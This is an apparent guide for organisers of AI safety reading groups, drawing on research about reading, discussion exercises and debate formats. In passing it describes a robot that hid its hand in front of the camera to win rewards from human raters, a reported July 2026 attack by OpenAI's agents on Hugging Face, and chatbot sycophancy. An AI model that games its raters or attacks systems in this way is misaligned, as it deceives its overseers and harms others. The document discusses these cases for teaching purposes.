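Most research on this comes from university courses. *It's a lot to take in* describes a study in which Burchfield and Sappington used the results of surprise quizzes given to 910 psychology students at a small American university between 1981 and 1997. On a given day, fewer than a third had done the reading, and the share fell over the period. The abstract of *Increasing Reading Compliance of Undergraduates* (2013) gives a similar figure for studies since the 1970s, no more than 30 per cent on any given day.

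Students' reports of how much they read vary. *College textbook reading assignments and class time activity* (Aagaard, Conner and Skidmore) surveyed 105 undergraduates, and about half said they did the assigned textbook reading. Students in a genetics course described by The Teaching Professor reported every week how much of the reading they had done before the lecture. In 54.4 per cent of answers they said they had done none of it, and in 33.3 per cent they said they had done some. The remaining answers, about one in eight, could have come from students who had done all of it.

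These figures are probably too pessimistic for an intro programme, because its participants have chosen to be there. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires found that most participants read the material before the session, although almost nobody did the exercises. Motivation does seem to matter in universities. In separate studies, Clump and colleagues put completion before class at about 27 per cent for undergraduates and 54 per cent for master's students. Before a test, which a student group doesn't have, the figures rose to about 70 and 84 per cent.

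If each of eight participants independently has a 70 per cent chance of doing the reading before the session, all eight will have done it in only about 6 per cent of sessions (0.7⁸). Even at 90 per cent, all eight will have done it in fewer than half. A facilitator who assigns pre-reading should therefore expect that someone hasn't done it, and that this person may stay quiet to avoid admitting it.

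The students Aagaard and colleagues surveyed thought in-class quizzes and graded study guides would be most likely to make them read. An ungraded quiz gives volunteers little reason to prepare, and it may keep those who haven't read from coming. Oregon State University's *Reading motivation strategies* lists other reasons for not reading that a student group can do more about, including texts that are too hard and having no contact with other students about the reading.

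Shared written comments address the lack of contact between readers. Washington University in St. Louis' *Encouraging Completion of Assigned Reading* describes a platform where students highlight a text and reply to each other's notes, and the professor can see how long they spend on each page. In a study by Eric Mazur, more than 90 per cent of students read all but a few of the assignments. Mazur was studying his own platform, however, and his students were taking a university course. In a comment under *How to run a high-energy reading group*, one organiser recommends a simpler version, copying the text into a shared document and asking everyone to leave a few comments. The facilitator can then see before the meeting who has read what and where people are confused.

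### Chatbot summaries

Most of this research predates chatbots, which let a participant prepare for a discussion in two minutes. HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* found near-universal use of AI among 1,054 undergraduates in the UK. The University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey* is more relevant. It found that 68 per cent of students used AI to summarise information, and that 71 per cent of those, or about 48 per cent of all respondents, used it on assigned readings and study materials.

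In a 2024 Harvard survey, covered in The Decoder's *Harvard study shows LLMs are already deeply rooted in students' daily lives*, a quarter of the students who used AI said it partly replaced office hours and required reading. A student who asks AI for a summary may still read the text, however.

Students may also under-report using AI summaries in place of the original reading. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) list summarising readings among the tasks for which most college students use AI. They also found that students report far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. In the national sample of 1,003 students, 8 per cent said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, but 50 per cent thought their peers did (Dartmouth, 2026). The survey can't show whether students are under-reporting their own misuse or overestimating their peers'.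 Either way, a show of hands isn't a reliable way for an organiser to find out who read the original.

Two small studies looked at how students use AI for reading over time. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025) analysed 124 sessions in which undergraduates used AI while reading for a course. It sorted their requests by the kind of thinking involved, from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim, and found that students read more passively over several weeks. Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research* covers an eight-week study of 15 undergraduates, not yet peer reviewed, which found that students read AI summaries instead of the text. An intro programme lasts about as long, so participants who read carefully at the start may no longer do so by the end.

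The loss is greatest for a group that wants to judge arguments. A summary of an essay on inner alignment may state that a trained system could pursue the wrong goal, but leave out the steps that are supposed to make this likely. Participants can then agree or disagree with the conclusion, but they can't examine the argument for it. The discussion may also lose variety. In Black Enterprise's *From Debate To Copy and Paste* (2026), a Yale student says that classmates who used to approach a text from different angles now all sound alike. This is an anecdote, but chatbots could plausibly have this effect if half the room has asked the same one about the same text.

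Chatbots also make home reading easier for people who get stuck. In the Dartmouth survey, 61 per cent of US students said they used AI to explain difficult concepts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a confusing paragraph in a technical paper may get much of the help a facilitator would have given. The case for reading during the session therefore now depends less on having an expert in the room and more on making sure people read the original.

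### Paper or screens

Setting aside session time for reading only achieves this if people use it to read. Another Yale student quoted by Black Enterprise describes classmates putting every PDF into a chatbot at the start of class. Reading group participants with open laptops could easily do the same.

Student organisers mostly favour paper. Those at the 2024 workshop thought that printed texts were easier to annotate and kept people away from other browser tabs. Harvard printed most of its readings, which some members preferred. The organiser of the effective altruism pilot disagreed because he found printouts expensive, heavy and inconvenient. He would now ask people to bring laptops, and he would print one to three copies for those who can't. He advised against phones because graphs are too small to read on them and messages distract people.

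Neither side compared how much people understood, so the argument for paper is that it reduces distractions. The printing cost is manageable for a small group. At 500 words a page, 12,000 words a week fill 24 pages, or 12 double-sided sheets. A group of eight would use 768 sheets over eight weeks, or fewer if people share the further readings. Loose texts are better than a bound book because the organiser can replace one without reprinting the rest. *AI, AGI, AI Safety* describes a closed-laptop rule at Carnegie Mellon that applies to discussion but not to reading, when people are most tempted to use a summary.

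Online groups can't hand out paper, and the Harvard and MIT organisers said they didn't know whether in-session reading would work in virtual meetings. The Boston summer programmes kept home reading for their online cohorts. Others have since tried it. *AI governance high energy reading group 3*, in Toronto, invited people to read and discuss short texts together in person or on Zoom. MIT AI Alignment ran its summer 2026 programme online, again with no work between meetings. Neither has published a comparison. An online facilitator can't see who has finished reading, so participants could type a word in the chat when they're done.

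### Mixed formats

The simplest compromise is to read in the session and let people read ahead if they want to. Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) offers this option, which helps slow readers and people who like to think about a text overnight. But anyone who has already read everything then has nothing to do for an hour. Xander123, who helped found the Harvard group, usually kept backup texts for them and didn't think they should arrive 30 minutes late instead.

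The UC Davis reading group (2025) planned to assign one essay every two weeks and set aside the first half of each 60-minute meeting for reading or rereading it. Thirty minutes is enough for the slowest member of an average group to read almost 6,000 words, so someone who comes unprepared can finish a medium-length essay. People who prepared can reread it, which is useful for a difficult argument, but they may stop preparing once they notice the reading time. The group was still recruiting its first members when it announced the plan, so there is no evidence yet of how people responded.

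In Buenos Aires, the organisers assign the reading and then split the group at the start of each session. People who completed the reading go straight to open questions, while the others get a brief summary. Prepared participants don't have to listen to an explanation of material they know, and nobody has to pretend to have done the reading. But this format requires two people who can lead a discussion, and a reliable summary makes it easier to skip the reading next week. It would make sense to bring the two groups back together after ten or fifteen minutes, so that the split doesn't become permanent.

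Another option is to begin the session with a summary. Academic journal clubs often work this way, with one member presenting a paper that most of the others have only skimmed. According to *How to run a high-energy reading group*, this suits groups of up to about 15 people, because only the presenter has much to prepare. It works less well for beginners. A newcomer who misunderstands an alignment paper will pass the mistake on to people who can't correct it, and if the facilitator presents every week, the programme becomes a lecture series.

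The organiser of the effective altruism pilot wanted to try giving each person a different text to read during the session and summarise for the others. Eight people reading 4,000 words each could cover 32,000 words in 20 minutes, compared with the 12,000 that a group can read together in an hour. Eight three-minute summaries would take another 24 minutes. He had not tested the idea and expected several problems. An obvious one is that nobody else could tell whether a summary was accurate. Giving each text to two people would halve the coverage to 16,000 words, but each reader would have someone to check the summary with. Even then, the format seems best for a week on governance proposals or research careers, where the texts are alternatives to each other, and would work badly for inner alignment, where everyone needs to follow the same argument.

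## Which prompts and exercises make people reason about the reading?

People who have read the text may still have nothing to say about it. In *How to run a high-energy reading group*, Tessa Alexanian describes a typical bad meeting of six people, two of whom have skimmed the text and two of whom haven't read it. Someone asks what surprised people about the paper, someone else looks through their notes for an answer, and most of the others stay quiet.

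Reading in the session would have helped, but the question would be poor even if all six people had read every word. To answer it, a person has to search the whole text for something surprising and decide whether it is worth saying aloud. Anyone who wasn't surprised has no answer, and when someone does answer, the others have no particular reason to reply.

A better prompt makes a specific claim, leaves room for disagreement and gives people something to produce. Suppose a cohort has read OpenAI's 2017 post on training AI systems with human feedback. In one example, a robot's developers wanted it to grasp an object, and people rated its attempts from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The facilitator's first draft of a prompt is "What did you find interesting about the post?", which could be improved in three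 steps:

1. Ask about a specific claim: "Why did people reward the robot when it wasn't holding anything?" Anyone who has read the post can try this, and the facilitator finds out whether they understood it. But there is one correct answer (the raters saw only what the camera showed), so the conversation may end after the first reply.
2. Add a possible disagreement: "A second camera would have exposed the trick. Would better checking also be enough for AI systems that are much more capable than this robot?" One person may expect people's tools for checking to keep improving. Another may think that people will eventually have to judge work they can't follow. Both could have understood the post perfectly well.
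3. Give people something to produce: "A company is training an AI to summarise 500-page books, and its reviewers have ten minutes to rate each summary. In pairs, write down how a bad summary could get a high rating, then change the process to prevent it." Each pair now has a proposal to report, and the other pairs can look for a way round it.

The last version probably needs 15 minutes, so a session has room for only one or two prompts like it. The first version is still useful as a two-minute check before a harder question.

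BlueDot Impact's experience supports the third step. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that discussions were generally more productive when participants had to improve a proposal than when they only had to criticise it or say whether it was useful. He gives no figures. The difference is probably because participants can criticise a technique by repeating the limitations listed in the paper, but they need some idea of how it works to improve it.

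Participants can also choose the prompts. A commenter under Alexanian's post also found that specific questions led to better discussions than big, vague ones, and suggests listing possible questions in a shared document. Everyone gets about five minutes to mark the ones they want to discuss, and the organiser can then form groups of three or four people interested in the same question. This keeps groups from spending 20 minutes on a question only the facilitator likes, although people may avoid the hardest questions.

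Vague questions work better when people write before they speak. BlueDot Impact opened its early 2024 sessions by giving everyone five minutes to write questions or comments about the reading, two minutes to read each other's, and eight minutes to discuss them. Nobody had to think of something while the others waited, and the facilitator could start with whichever comment looked most promising.

### Four exercises from BlueDot's 2024 course

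The opening round came from BlueDot Impact's minute-by-minute plans for its March 2024 alignment course. BlueDot replaced those plans in June 2024 and has changed its courses again since, so they are not its current advice. They are still useful because Jones later reported how several of the exercises went. The table gives times in minutes.

| Exercise | Alone | In pairs | As a group | Written takeaway | Total |
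|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-pair-share | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 29 |
| Statement vote | 5 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 33 |
| Peer teaching | Research at home | 14 | 23, including 2 for instructions | None | 37 |
| Release scenario | 13, in two parts | None | 24, in two parts | None | 37 |

In think-pair-share, people write alone, talk in pairs and then discuss as a group. Before BlueDot's first session, each participant researched a serious software failure. In the session, they wrote about which features of that failure might also apply to AI systems that did most jobs or made government decisions. They then compared answers with a partner, and one or two people summarised their pair's discussion for the group.

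The exercise gives everyone time to form a view before hearing from the most confident person. In a group of eight, it also gives each person about six minutes to speak, compared with two and a half if the whole group spent the 21 minutes in one conversation.

BlueDot used the same structure for technical material but started with a memory test. In the interpretability session, participants put the papers away and wrote what they remembered about circuits, which are groups of connected features inside a neural network. Pairs then worked through specific questions, such as how a feature that detects dog heads differs from a circuit that contains one. BlueDot's plan for the session noted that this material confused people and included instructions for facilitators to visit the pairs, who could otherwise spend nine minutes agreeing on a mistake.

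#### Statement votes

In the statement vote, each participant marked how much they agreed with six claims, based on their first reaction. One claim was that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, would arrive within 15 years. Others were that people won't hand over control to systems they don't understand, and that aligning AI requires "solving" moral philosophy. Pairs then looked for claims they had voted on differently and tried to find the beliefs behind the difference. In their written takeaway, participants could say where they had changed their minds.

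A vote is most useful when people disagree. Jones found that BlueDot's lead cohorts, which met before the others, probably agreed too much. BlueDot tried different statements during the week, but Jones still thought the statements could be more controversial. If eight people split four to four on a claim, a random pair has a 57 per cent chance of disagreeing, compared with 25 per cent if they split seven to one. A facilitator who can see the votes should therefore pair people who disagree.

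The wording of a prompt matters too. Two people may vote differently on whether transformative AI will arrive within 15 years because one of them is imagining a much more powerful system. Settling the definition takes only a minute, but if nobody notices the difference, the pair will spend ten minutes arguing about different questions.

At UBC, Lucy and Josh ran a standing agree-or-disagree exercise at their group's launch event, which more than 50 people attended. An organiser read out a statement such as "I am hopeful about the development of AI", and people spread out across the room from "agree" to "disagree". They had three minutes to talk to their neighbours and then, if there was time, shared their thoughts with everyone. The activity was scheduled for 15 minutes. The organisers called it a hit, but found the discussion topics on paper around the room less useful than they had expected.

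The standing vote suited a party because strangers could join without having read anything. It works less well as a reasoning exercise because people end up standing next to those who agree with them. A facilitator could ask people to find a partner from another part of the room. Having everyone write down their answer first would also help, because people may follow a crowd they see forming at one end.

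#### Peer teaching

In BlueDot's peer-teaching exercise, each participant researched a real case of misalignment at home, then met someone who had studied a different case. One person taught for seven minutes without looking at their notes, while the other asked questions until they understood. They then swapped roles for another seven minutes.

Back in the group, two to four participants each explained their partner's case from memory. They had to say what the system's developers wanted, what the system did, and whether this was outer or inner misalignment. The partner then said whether the summary was accurate and added any missing details. Nodding along to a partner's explanation wasn't enough, because the facilitator might ask any participant to repeat it to everyone.

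Jones reports that participants consistently named these activities among their favourites in interviews and feedback. They liked studying one topic in more depth, and expecting to teach it gave them a reason to do the exercise. By contrast, the written exercises in the 2021 programme were rated poorly. The few complaints in 2024 were that some of the extra reading was very technical and that the activity went badly when people hadn't prepared properly.

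A group that reads during the session can adapt the exercise by printing two half-page cases and giving one to each member of a pair. The facilitator should know both cases well, because if the teacher has misunderstood a case, the learner will repeat the mistake and the teacher will confirm that the summary is accurate.

#### The release scenario

BlueDot's first session also included a 45-minute role-play. In the scenario, the facilitator has learned that a company called Agentia AI will release a powerful system in 24 hours, and nobody else outside the company knows. The system can do many remote jobs, millions of copies can run at a fraction of the cost of human labour, and it usually but not always does what people want. Participants spent eight minutes writing ideas and twelve agreeing on a plan.

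The facilitator then told participants that world leaders had believed the group's warning but failed to act in time, and that North Korea had stolen the model and was threatening to use it. Participants had another five minutes alone and twelve together to advise the leaders. The scenario made people decide who could stop a release and what to do if that failed, questions they can easily avoid in a general conversation about risk.

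According to Jones, most participants found the role-play engaging and many said they had learned from it. Some doubted that it was realistic, so BlueDot changed the scenario and gave facilitators more guidance on answering questions about it. Participants may also accept the plot's assumptions without noticing. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports some feedback that discussions in the governance session had focused too much on the United States or led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor. The facilitator could leave out the thief's nationality, since the group can reason about a stolen model without it.

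The scenario depends less on the text than the other three exercises do. A participant could contribute for 37 minutes without using anything they had read. The facilitator could prevent this by requiring each group to cite one claim from the reading in its plan and explain what it would do differently if that claim were false.

### How BlueDot's sessions have changed

According to Jones, BlueDot's next course, in June 2024, added comprehension questions that participants marked themselves, and people liked them. A couple of participants complained that the sessions had become repetitive by the end, but BlueDot kept think-pair-share and peer teaching because Jones thought they taught the concepts very well and few people had complained.

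The best balance between pairs and whole-group discussion depended partly on cohort size. In session recordings and feedback from March, Jones found that small cohorts wanted more group discussion and large ones wanted more time in breakout rooms. BlueDot therefore told facilitators they could change the timings. The cohorts' preferences make sense because splitting up adds much less speaking time per person in a group of four than in a group of ten.

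Some courses still use the format of home preparation followed by a video call. In BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a current course on the future of AI and how to influence it, participants spend three hours reading and writing before each two-hour call, which they join in groups of about eight. They can take the course over five days or five weeks.

Peer teaching now affects what people read. An earlier 2026 version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* offered four optional topics on threats, including pandemics and the concentration of power. BlueDot Impact's current technical course offers four on how AI companies test for safety, one each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A guide by a BlueDot Impact facilitator recommends that participants divide such options among themselves at the end of the previous session, so that each person prepares something the others haven't read.

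The facilitator now also has participants write what they learned and their open questions in a shared document before the call. Participants spend the first few minutes of the call commenting on each other's entries. The facilitator writes answers to the exercises in advance, which makes it easier to challenge a weak answer. The facilitator also asks anyone who hasn't prepared to join another session.

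The 2024 plans told people to teach without their notes, but this facilitator expects adequately prepared participants to explain their topic "likely using their notes". Using notes is more comfortable for the person teaching, but it may make the exercise less effective because it removes the practice in remembering the material.

Later parts of the course also require participants to reach a view. BlueDot Impact's current unit list includes "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation", and in the last unit participants make a plan and, if they want, a one-page summary. The first unit has a section called "Responding to the Hugging Face incident". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI described the next month in its *Incident Technical Report*. A real incident like this could replace much of the Agentia story, and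 participants wouldn't have to ask whether it could happen. They could propose a response and then compare it with what the companies did.

BlueDot Impact lets student groups adapt its current discussion documents, which assume that participants have already spent hours reading and writing. A student group that reads during the session has about an hour left, enough for one full exercise and a short discussion of another text.

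Some online courses put the prompts inside the reading instead. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a participant describes weekly modules that mix texts with test questions, reflection exercises and an AI tutor, and says this made reading an active process. This is only one satisfied participant's account, but a student group can try something similar by printing a question halfway down the page, which would give the fastest readers something to do while the others finish.

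### Reading roles

Roles also give people a task while they read. In *How to run a high-energy reading group*, Alexanian lists five, which she adapted from the literature circles she knew from school:

- The summariser gives a three- to five-minute summary.
- The discussion generator brings one or two questions.
- The highlighter picks one or two passages that deserve more attention.
- The concept enricher looks up one or two confusing words or ideas and explains them.
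- The connector suggests a way to apply the text to their own life or work.

The summariser speaks first. The others then take turns, and the discussion generator asks another question between contributions. Everyone has to read at least part of the text to do their job, and having to hear from each person limits long tangents.

Ninell and Karan used these roles in their groups of four to six in Berkeley in 2022. They assigned roles only for the first of each week's four or five readings, which they thought was enough, and rotated them weekly because the summariser and discussion generator had more work. They reported that the roles made people read and talk. The connector was the least useful, because people mentioned obvious applications anyway and the connector had to invent one when a text had no obvious application. Ninell and Karan wanted more discussion generators instead.

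The Berkeley organisers did not run a group without roles, so they couldn't tell how much the roles helped. They may well have been right about the connector, because students can rarely use a paper on interpretability in their daily lives. Alexanian's group, by contrast, was reading about how to run better events and could use the advice at work.

Alexanian advises against using roles in groups of more than about six people, or when the organiser doesn't know who will come. Unpredictable attendance is a serious problem for an intro programme. If each of five people independently has an 80 per cent chance of attending, all five will be there only about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the missing person may be the summariser. In-session reading avoids this because the facilitator can assign roles after everyone arrives. In a group of eight, two people could share each of four roles, leaving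 out the connector.

### Experiments on discussion and memory

The reports from BlueDot, UBC and Berkeley record what organisers noticed and what participants enjoyed. Experiments in university courses, mostly in science, measured learning more directly.

In 2001 Catherine Crouch and Eric Mazur published ten years of results from peer instruction in introductory physics at Harvard. The lecturer poses a multiple-choice question about a concept, and students answer alone. They then try to convince their neighbours, answer again and hear the explanation. Crouch and Mazur gave students a standard test of basic mechanics before and after the course, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the students' scores showed. A student who rises from 70 to 85 per cent has gained half of the 30 points available.

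Students in 1990, the last year of traditional lectures, achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement on the test. Students in 1991, the first year of peer instruction, achieved about half. The comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because the students were different and later improvements coincided with other changes to the course, but the test had correct answers, unlike a survey of career plans.

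Crouch and Mazur also found that discussion was most useful when 35 to 70 per cent of students had answered correctly at first. If hardly anyone understands the question, neighbours can't help each other, and if almost everyone does, there is little to discuss. BlueDot had a similar problem with statements that everyone agreed on, although a vote on a statement has no correct answer for people to move towards.

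In 2009, Michelle Smith and colleagues tested whether students do better after discussion simply because they copy a confident neighbour. In a genetics course with 350 undergraduates, students answered a question alone, discussed it and answered it again. They then worked alone on a new question about the same concept, before learning the correct answer to either. Over 16 pairs of questions, 52 per cent of answers were correct at first, 68 per cent after discussion and 73 per cent on the new question.

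Copying can't explain the last figure, because students no longer had a neighbour's answer to copy. Some of the rise may have come from time already spent on a similar question, since every student took part in the discussions. In a 2011 follow-up study, Smith and colleagues found that students learned more from peer discussion followed by the instructor's explanation than from either alone. A facilitator should therefore let pairs struggle with a technical question and then explain the answer, rather than only asking for other views.

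Research on retrieval practice, the act of recalling something from memory, supports putting the notes away. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had 120 undergraduates study short passages on scientific topics. The students then either reread a passage or wrote down everything they could remember, without seeing the text or getting any feedback. Those who reread it remembered more of its ideas five minutes later (81 per cent against 75), but those who practised recalling it remembered more after a week (56 per cent against 42).

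The delay matters for an intro programme because meetings are a week apart and people need to remember earlier ideas. Spending three minutes writing from memory at the end of a session is probably better preparation for the next one than rereading the text. But the researchers only measured how much of a short passage students could recall, and someone can recall an argument without being able to judge it.

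Aloysius Koh and colleagues tested the same idea on teaching in 2018. People studied a science text, then either taught it without notes, taught it with notes, practised recalling it without teaching, or did arithmetic. On a comprehension test a week later, those who had taught without notes did better than those who had used notes, and about as well as those who had only practised recall. Much of the benefit of teaching may therefore come from having to remember the material. BlueDot was right to tell people not to look at their notes, and the facilitator who now expects people to use them may be giving up the most useful part of the exercise.

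#### When learning feels less effective

Participants may not notice which methods help them. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned 149 Harvard physics students to one of two versions of a class on static equilibrium, then switched them for a class on fluids. In one version, an experienced instructor gave a polished lecture and worked through the problems. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions.

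A 2019 study compared an active version of a class with a lecture. Students in the active version scored about half a standard deviation higher on a multiple-choice test straight after class, but felt that they had learned less, by about the same margin. The researchers suggested that a fluent lecture makes a subject seem easier than it is, while struggling with a problem makes students notice what they don't know.

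An organiser should therefore be careful about dropping an exercise because it got a lower rating than a relaxed conversation or a guest talk. But Deslauriers and colleagues compared active work with a lecture, while a student group usually chooses between a structured exercise and a free discussion, which already requires some effort. The difference in learning might therefore be smaller. BlueDot's participants also liked peer teaching, which suggests that demanding exercises don't always feel unproductive.

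#### Questions without a right answer

All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could mark. Some alignment questions also have correct answers, such as what superposition means or why the robot earned a reward for an empty hand. For these questions, the experiments give good reason to have people write from memory, discuss in pairs and then hear the answer.

When a group discusses whether good AIs will protect people from bad ones, organisers can't use growing agreement as a sign of success. If three people out of eight agree with the claim before the discussion and seven agree afterwards, the group may have learned something, or it may have followed its most persuasive member. A group that still disagrees after 15 minutes may have reasoned well.

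BlueDot's results show the same gap. Jones judged that participants in the June 2024 course picked up knowledge of the field very well, and most of those he interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. He was less satisfied with their critical thinking, and thought the discussions contributed to it somewhat but not very directly. These judgements were subjective, but Jones had good reason to hope that the discussions worked.

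Combining two of BlueDot's exercises would make the reasoning easier to check. After a vote on a statement, each person could explain to the group why their partner voted differently, and the partner could say whether the explanation was fair. The explanation can be right or wrong even when the statement has no correct answer. Unlike in exercises where people argue for an assigned position, the partner holds the view being explained and can correct a caricature of it.

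### Hands-on tasks

None of these exercises requires participants to build anything. At OASIS 3.0, the 2024 workshop for organisers, the vote was 7 to 2.5 against the claim that even intro programmes should have hands-on content, such as writing code. Organisers raised the concern that few people completed take-home coding exercises, and the Buenos Aires group had the same trouble with its own exercises.

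The vote was on whether all intro programmes should include such work, so someone could vote against it and still think it helps a technical cohort. Organisers also discussed the argument that practical work attracts "doers" and complements a programme that is otherwise only discussion. Some replied that a group can attract such people by showing members' projects on its website, without adding code to the intro programme.

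The best argument for hands-on work is that it lets people considering a technical career try the work. In *I made an AI safety fellowship*, an organiser recommends showing Andrej Karpathy's video on coding a small language model, a session some students found the most valuable. In about 6 per cent of responses to Jones's March 2024 survey, people wanted more technical content. BlueDot added optional technical exercises, and Jones reports that some participants in the next course still wanted more coding.

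Few people took part in optional projects at UBC. Lucy and Josh first offered one during the reading break, and a few people expressed interest, but nobody did a project. They then held a small hackathon without mentors in the week before final exams, and two people came. They think they should have made the project compulsory and said so from the start. Their successors plan to include a project in each programme, such as a blog post or a paper replication, with ideas of a manageable size.

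UBC's separate coding programme did better. It accepted 15 of 26 applicants and met for four hours every Thursday evening for seven weeks to work through ARENA, a course of programming exercises for people entering AI safety research. Few people dropped out, although the group got only halfway through the first chapter. Participants had signed up to write code, had set aside time for it, and had a PhD student in the room to help, unlike people who join a reading group and are assigned a programming notebook as homework.

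More support may also help people finish projects. In BlueDot's March 2024 course, 74 per cent of participants attended the last discussion session, but only 54 per cent came to the first project session a week later, and 36 per cent submitted a project. BlueDot had put people into new cohorts for the project phase. In June it kept the cohorts together and added templates, sample projects and regular goals. The share submitting a project rose to 50 per cent, and judges rated more of the projects as high quality. BlueDot made several changes at once, so it is unclear which of them helped.

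A short practical task during the session avoids most of these problems. In BlueDot Impact's March 2024 plans, participants studied the weaknesses of models trained with human feedback, such as repeating a user's opinions back to them or giving wrong answers that look right. They guessed the cause of one weakness, compared explanations with one partner and discussed solutions with another. They then had seven minutes to make a real chatbot show that weakness. According to Jones, most participants found this engaging.

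This exercise tests a claim from the reading and requires no coding or software installation. The facilitator should try each example shortly before the meeting. BlueDot could reproduce eight of its ten listed problems with ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2024, but a newer model may not make the same mistakes. If it doesn't, the group can discuss whether the developers fixed the cause or only the familiar examples, and try to write a prompt to test which.

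## What do debate-style sessions add?

In an ordinary discussion, people argue for what they already believe. If seven of eight participants think advanced AI is dangerous, the eighth has to supply every objection or keep quiet. Debate-style sessions assign people to each side of a question, so a group can hear arguments for a view that few of its members hold.

### Three ways to stage a disagreement

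The assigned-side debate is the most familiar format. The organiser writes a motion and assigns people to argue for or against it, preferably by tossing a coin. The teams prepare for ten or fifteen minutes, then take turns speaking and answering each other's points. A judge or the audience usually picks a winner.

Structured academic controversy replaces the contest with a shared task. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, put students into groups of four and split each group into two pairs, which go through five steps:

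1. Each pair researches its assigned position and prepares the best case for it.
2. The pairs present their cases. Listeners take notes and ask about anything unclear.
3. The pairs argue. They ask for evidence, attack weak reasoning and defend their own side.
4. The pairs swap sides, and each presents the best case for the position it has just attacked.
5. Everyone drops their assigned side, and the four write a joint position using the best evidence from both.

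Each student then takes a test on both positions. These pairs need each other's arguments to write the report and pass the test, whereas a debating team has no reason to make its opponents look good.

A group can use a devil's advocate without splitting into teams. The group states its view, the facilitator asks one member to look for flaws in it, and the others have to answer the objections or change their minds. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes an alternative. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the term "devil's advocate" comes from a post that the Catholic Church created in 1587 for someone to argue against candidates for sainthood.

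Any of these formats can use the check suggested for statement votes, in which one person states another's view and that person says whether the summary is fair. If it isn't, they explain what is missing and the speaker tries again. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, the "ideological Turing test", in which judges try to distinguish the imitation from answers by people who hold the view. If nobody in the room holds the view, the group can compare its summary with a text by someone who does.

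### A 45-minute session on slowing AI development

In 2026, informed people disagree about whether governments should slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. "Slow" could mean an extra month of testing, a ban, or something in between, so the facilitator should print a definition under the debate motion. One workable definition is a legal limit on the computing power used to train any one model. Regulators would raise the limit only when independent testers are satisfied with the safeguards on existing models.

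*Applying constructive controversy* (Vollmer, Gockel and Manser, 2025) describes a structured controversy that took 85 minutes, including 30 minutes of preparation. The timetable below cuts it to 45 minutes for groups of four, mostly by giving people prepared briefs and leaving out a second open argument after people swap sides.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Everyone privately scores their support for the motion from 0 to 10 and writes down what would change their mind |
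| 3–11 | Each pair reads a half-page brief and prepares its case |
| 11–21 | Each pair presents for two minutes, then the four argue for six |
| 21–24 | The pairs swap briefs and seats, and prepare the other case |
| 24–32 | Each pair presents its new side for two minutes, and the pair that argued it first says whether the account was fair |
| 32–41 | Everyone drops their assigned side, and the four write a joint position |
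| 41–45 | Everyone privately scores the motion again and writes down the best argument against their own view |

The brief in favour of slowing down has two arguments:

- Companies can build new models faster than anyone can find out how the last ones behave. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that developers can't reliably predict what their systems will do. More time between models would let testers find such problems while the systems are still weak enough to contain.
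- No company can safely slow down alone. One that waits will lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a slower race. A legal limit on all of them removes that penalty.

The brief against also has two:

- A limit only binds developers who obey it. If American companies stop and others carry on, the lead passes to the others, who may be less careful and harder to inspect.
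- A slowdown may buy less safety than it seems to. Researchers learn about dangerous behaviour partly by studying the newest models, and they would have fewer of these to study. Companies would meanwhile keep buying chips and improving their training methods, so capabilities could jump when the limit is lifted.

When the pairs swap sides, each can check whether the other was listening. Suppose the pair that first supported a slowdown now begins, "Companies should be free to make money, and the risks are exaggerated." The original opponents can reject this because they made neither claim. A better attempt would be "If China ignores the limit, the most powerful systems will belong to developers we can't inspect, and we'll have given up our influence over how they are built."

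Johnson and colleagues want all four students to agree on a synthesis. On a question like this one, a group should also be allowed to record what it still disagrees about. A good joint position might be "We would support a limit that both the United States and China signed, if inspectors could count the chips in large data centres. We disagree about whether the United States should act alone, because two of us think China would catch up within a year and two of us don't." The group can then look up evidence on how quickly China would catch up before the next meeting.

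#### When one side is weaker

A pair may do badly because it has missed a good argument. The facilitator can visit the pair during preparation and ask a question that leads to it, such as "What happens to the chips that companies buy while the limit is in force?" Keeping a spare argument for each side also helps. Opponents can say that a slowdown would delay medical discoveries, and supporters can say that governments can lift an unnecessary limit but can't recall a dangerous model after copies have spread. The facilitator shouldn't argue for the weak side in front of everyone, because the other pair would then have to debate the most knowledgeable person in the room.

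Sometimes a side is weak because the evidence is against it. Coaching won't produce a good case that AI systems always do what their developers intend, and the facilitator shouldn't pretend otherwise. The solution is to change the motion. For example, if the first private scores show that nearly everyone supports a slowdown, the facilitator can add "even if China refuses to join", which will probably divide the group.

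Attendance also affects the plan. Eight people make two groups of four, and seven make a group of four and a group of three. Vollmer and colleagues had two teams of three and two of five among their 29 teams, so uneven groups can work. In a group of three, one person has to prepare alone and should probably get the easier side.

### Debates in alignment groups and courses

Organisers have documented few debates, and hardly any in introductory programmes. No discussion session in BlueDot Impact's March 2024 plans assigned people a side. Participants did study debate as a way of overseeing AI, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and they spent 30 minutes thinking of ways to improve it. The governance session came closer to the motion above. Participants voted on whether six policies would reduce risk, including a ban on private US organisations training models 100 times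 larger than GPT-4, and then compared reasons in pairs. If both partners liked a policy, they were to consider how it could backfire. This takes a minute or two and gives people who agree something to argue about.

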